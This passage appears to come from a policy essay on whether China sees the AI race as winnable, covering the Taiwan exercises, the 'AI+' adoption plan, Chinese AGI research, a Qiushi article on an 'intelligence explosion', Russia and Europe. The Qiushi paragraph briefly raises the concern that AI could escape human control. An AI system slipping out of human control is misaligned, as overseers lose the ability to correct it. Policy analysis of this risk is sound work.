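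Pressure on Taiwan could hurt American AI companies, which depend on chips made there. China held large military exercises around the island in December 2025, but Beijing presented them as a warning against Taiwanese independence and foreign interference, and its claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race. A blockade would also cut off the supply of new Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The exercises are therefore poor evidence that Beijing is desperate about AI, though if it came to fear defeat in AI, it would have another reason to act on its claim.

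### Does Beijing believe there is a finish line?

A state that expects the AI race to have no decisive end has no reason to surrender when it falls behind, or to gamble everything to avoid defeat. It would improve its models, use them widely and accept second place for a while, which is roughly what China is doing now.

China's official AI targets are mostly about adoption. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on control and on getting AI into every level of the economy. *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) contrasts China's several goals with the American obsession with AGI.

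Other specialists think this account leaves out China's pursuit of AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Chinese planners see AGI and adoption as supporting each other. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds that the state is pursuing both. The state funds several routes to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns from the physical world through robots.

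The two sides are partly answering different questions. Jamestown and CSET give good reasons to think that Beijing wants AGI, but a government can want AGI without believing that the first country to build it wins for good. Beijing is funding several slow routes to AGI at once, which suggests it doesn't believe this, because a government that expected the contest to end in two years would probably put its scarce chips into the fastest route.

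ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Chinese interest in AGI as a movement that began outside government and is gradually gaining influence at the top of government. It also notes that Chinese developers use the term "AGI" differently, so they may already be doing work that Americans would call a step towards it. Even if Beijing decided to race, ChinaTalk does not expect it to rush to build the all-powerful software that American companies have in mind.

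The companies have gone further than the government. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, calls self-improving AI a critical pathway to AGI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That difference matters because the argument for a decisive advantage depends mainly on AI continuing to improve itself far beyond human ability.

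The strongest official language so far is a November warning of an "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan knows of nothing stronger on the subject in so authoritative an outlet, while others may read it as the journal's own view. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article does not call for slowing down, but it is about losing control of AI rather than losing to the United States, so an official who took it seriously would have more reason to bargain than to race.

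Forecasters also shortened their timelines that month. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". Everyone who wrote it now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. The *Qiushi* article came out on 16 November, and Trump announced his agreement with Xi on "joint guardrails" on 20 November.

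These events may not be connected, because the two governments had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence in September, and Chinese officials were already worried about Mythos in July. The officials seem to have reacted more to what American models could do than to predictions about what would come next. If so, a striking demonstration could change Beijing's beliefs quickly, while a forecast alone might have little effect.

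### Russia and Europe

Russia shows that a state can believe leadership in AI is decisive without seriously trying to achieve it. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Nine years later some Russian businesses rely on Chinese models, and BFM.ru's *Reuters* (2026) reports that they do not consider delays to the next Chinese models critical. That fits a trailing state that has stopped competing and uses what others release. But the war in Ukraine and Western sanctions have also left Russia with less money and fewer chips, so we cannot attribute its position to discouragement alone. Russia also still has nuclear weapons and capable hackers, which it could use without a leading AI industry.

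scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete seriously in AI but has shown no meaningful interest in doing so. The European Union does plan to build very large AI computing centres, and in October 2025 it adopted a strategy to increase AI use by companies and public services. One likely reason Europe is not more alarmed about trailing is that most of its governments are American allies. They may worry about depending on American companies, but they do not expect an American victory to threaten their survival, so their penalty for losing is small.

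### Why this may not last

We can infer little from China's present conduct about what it would do if the United States were about to win. China trails by several months and has a chance to catch up whenever a new method leaks. In that position, a government has good reason to keep competing whether or not it believes the race has a finish line, so China's steady effort doesn't show which it believes.

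Companies also make most of the choices described here. Moonshot decides where to rent chips, and DeepSeek decides which weights to publish. The Party leadership would decide whether to sabotage an American data centre or blockade Taiwan, and it has revealed much less about its thinking. Companies' behaviour does not necessarily indicate how the leadership would act, since companies can go bankrupt but do not have to fear conquest.

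China may also have fewer peaceful ways to catch up in the future. The United States is restricting China's access to rented chips while American companies are getting better at blocking distillation. If both efforts succeed, China will fall further behind, which could discourage it. Their success could also convince Beijing that it has no safe way left to catch up, much as the oil embargo of 1941 helped convince Japan that it had no safe options. For now, China can still rent some computing power, make chips of its own and learn from published research.

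Beijing may also misjudge how far behind it is, because it can test the models that American companies sell but not the ones they keep for their own research. It could believe it was six months behind and suddenly learn that it was two years behind. It would then have to choose between the responses it has so far been able to avoid.
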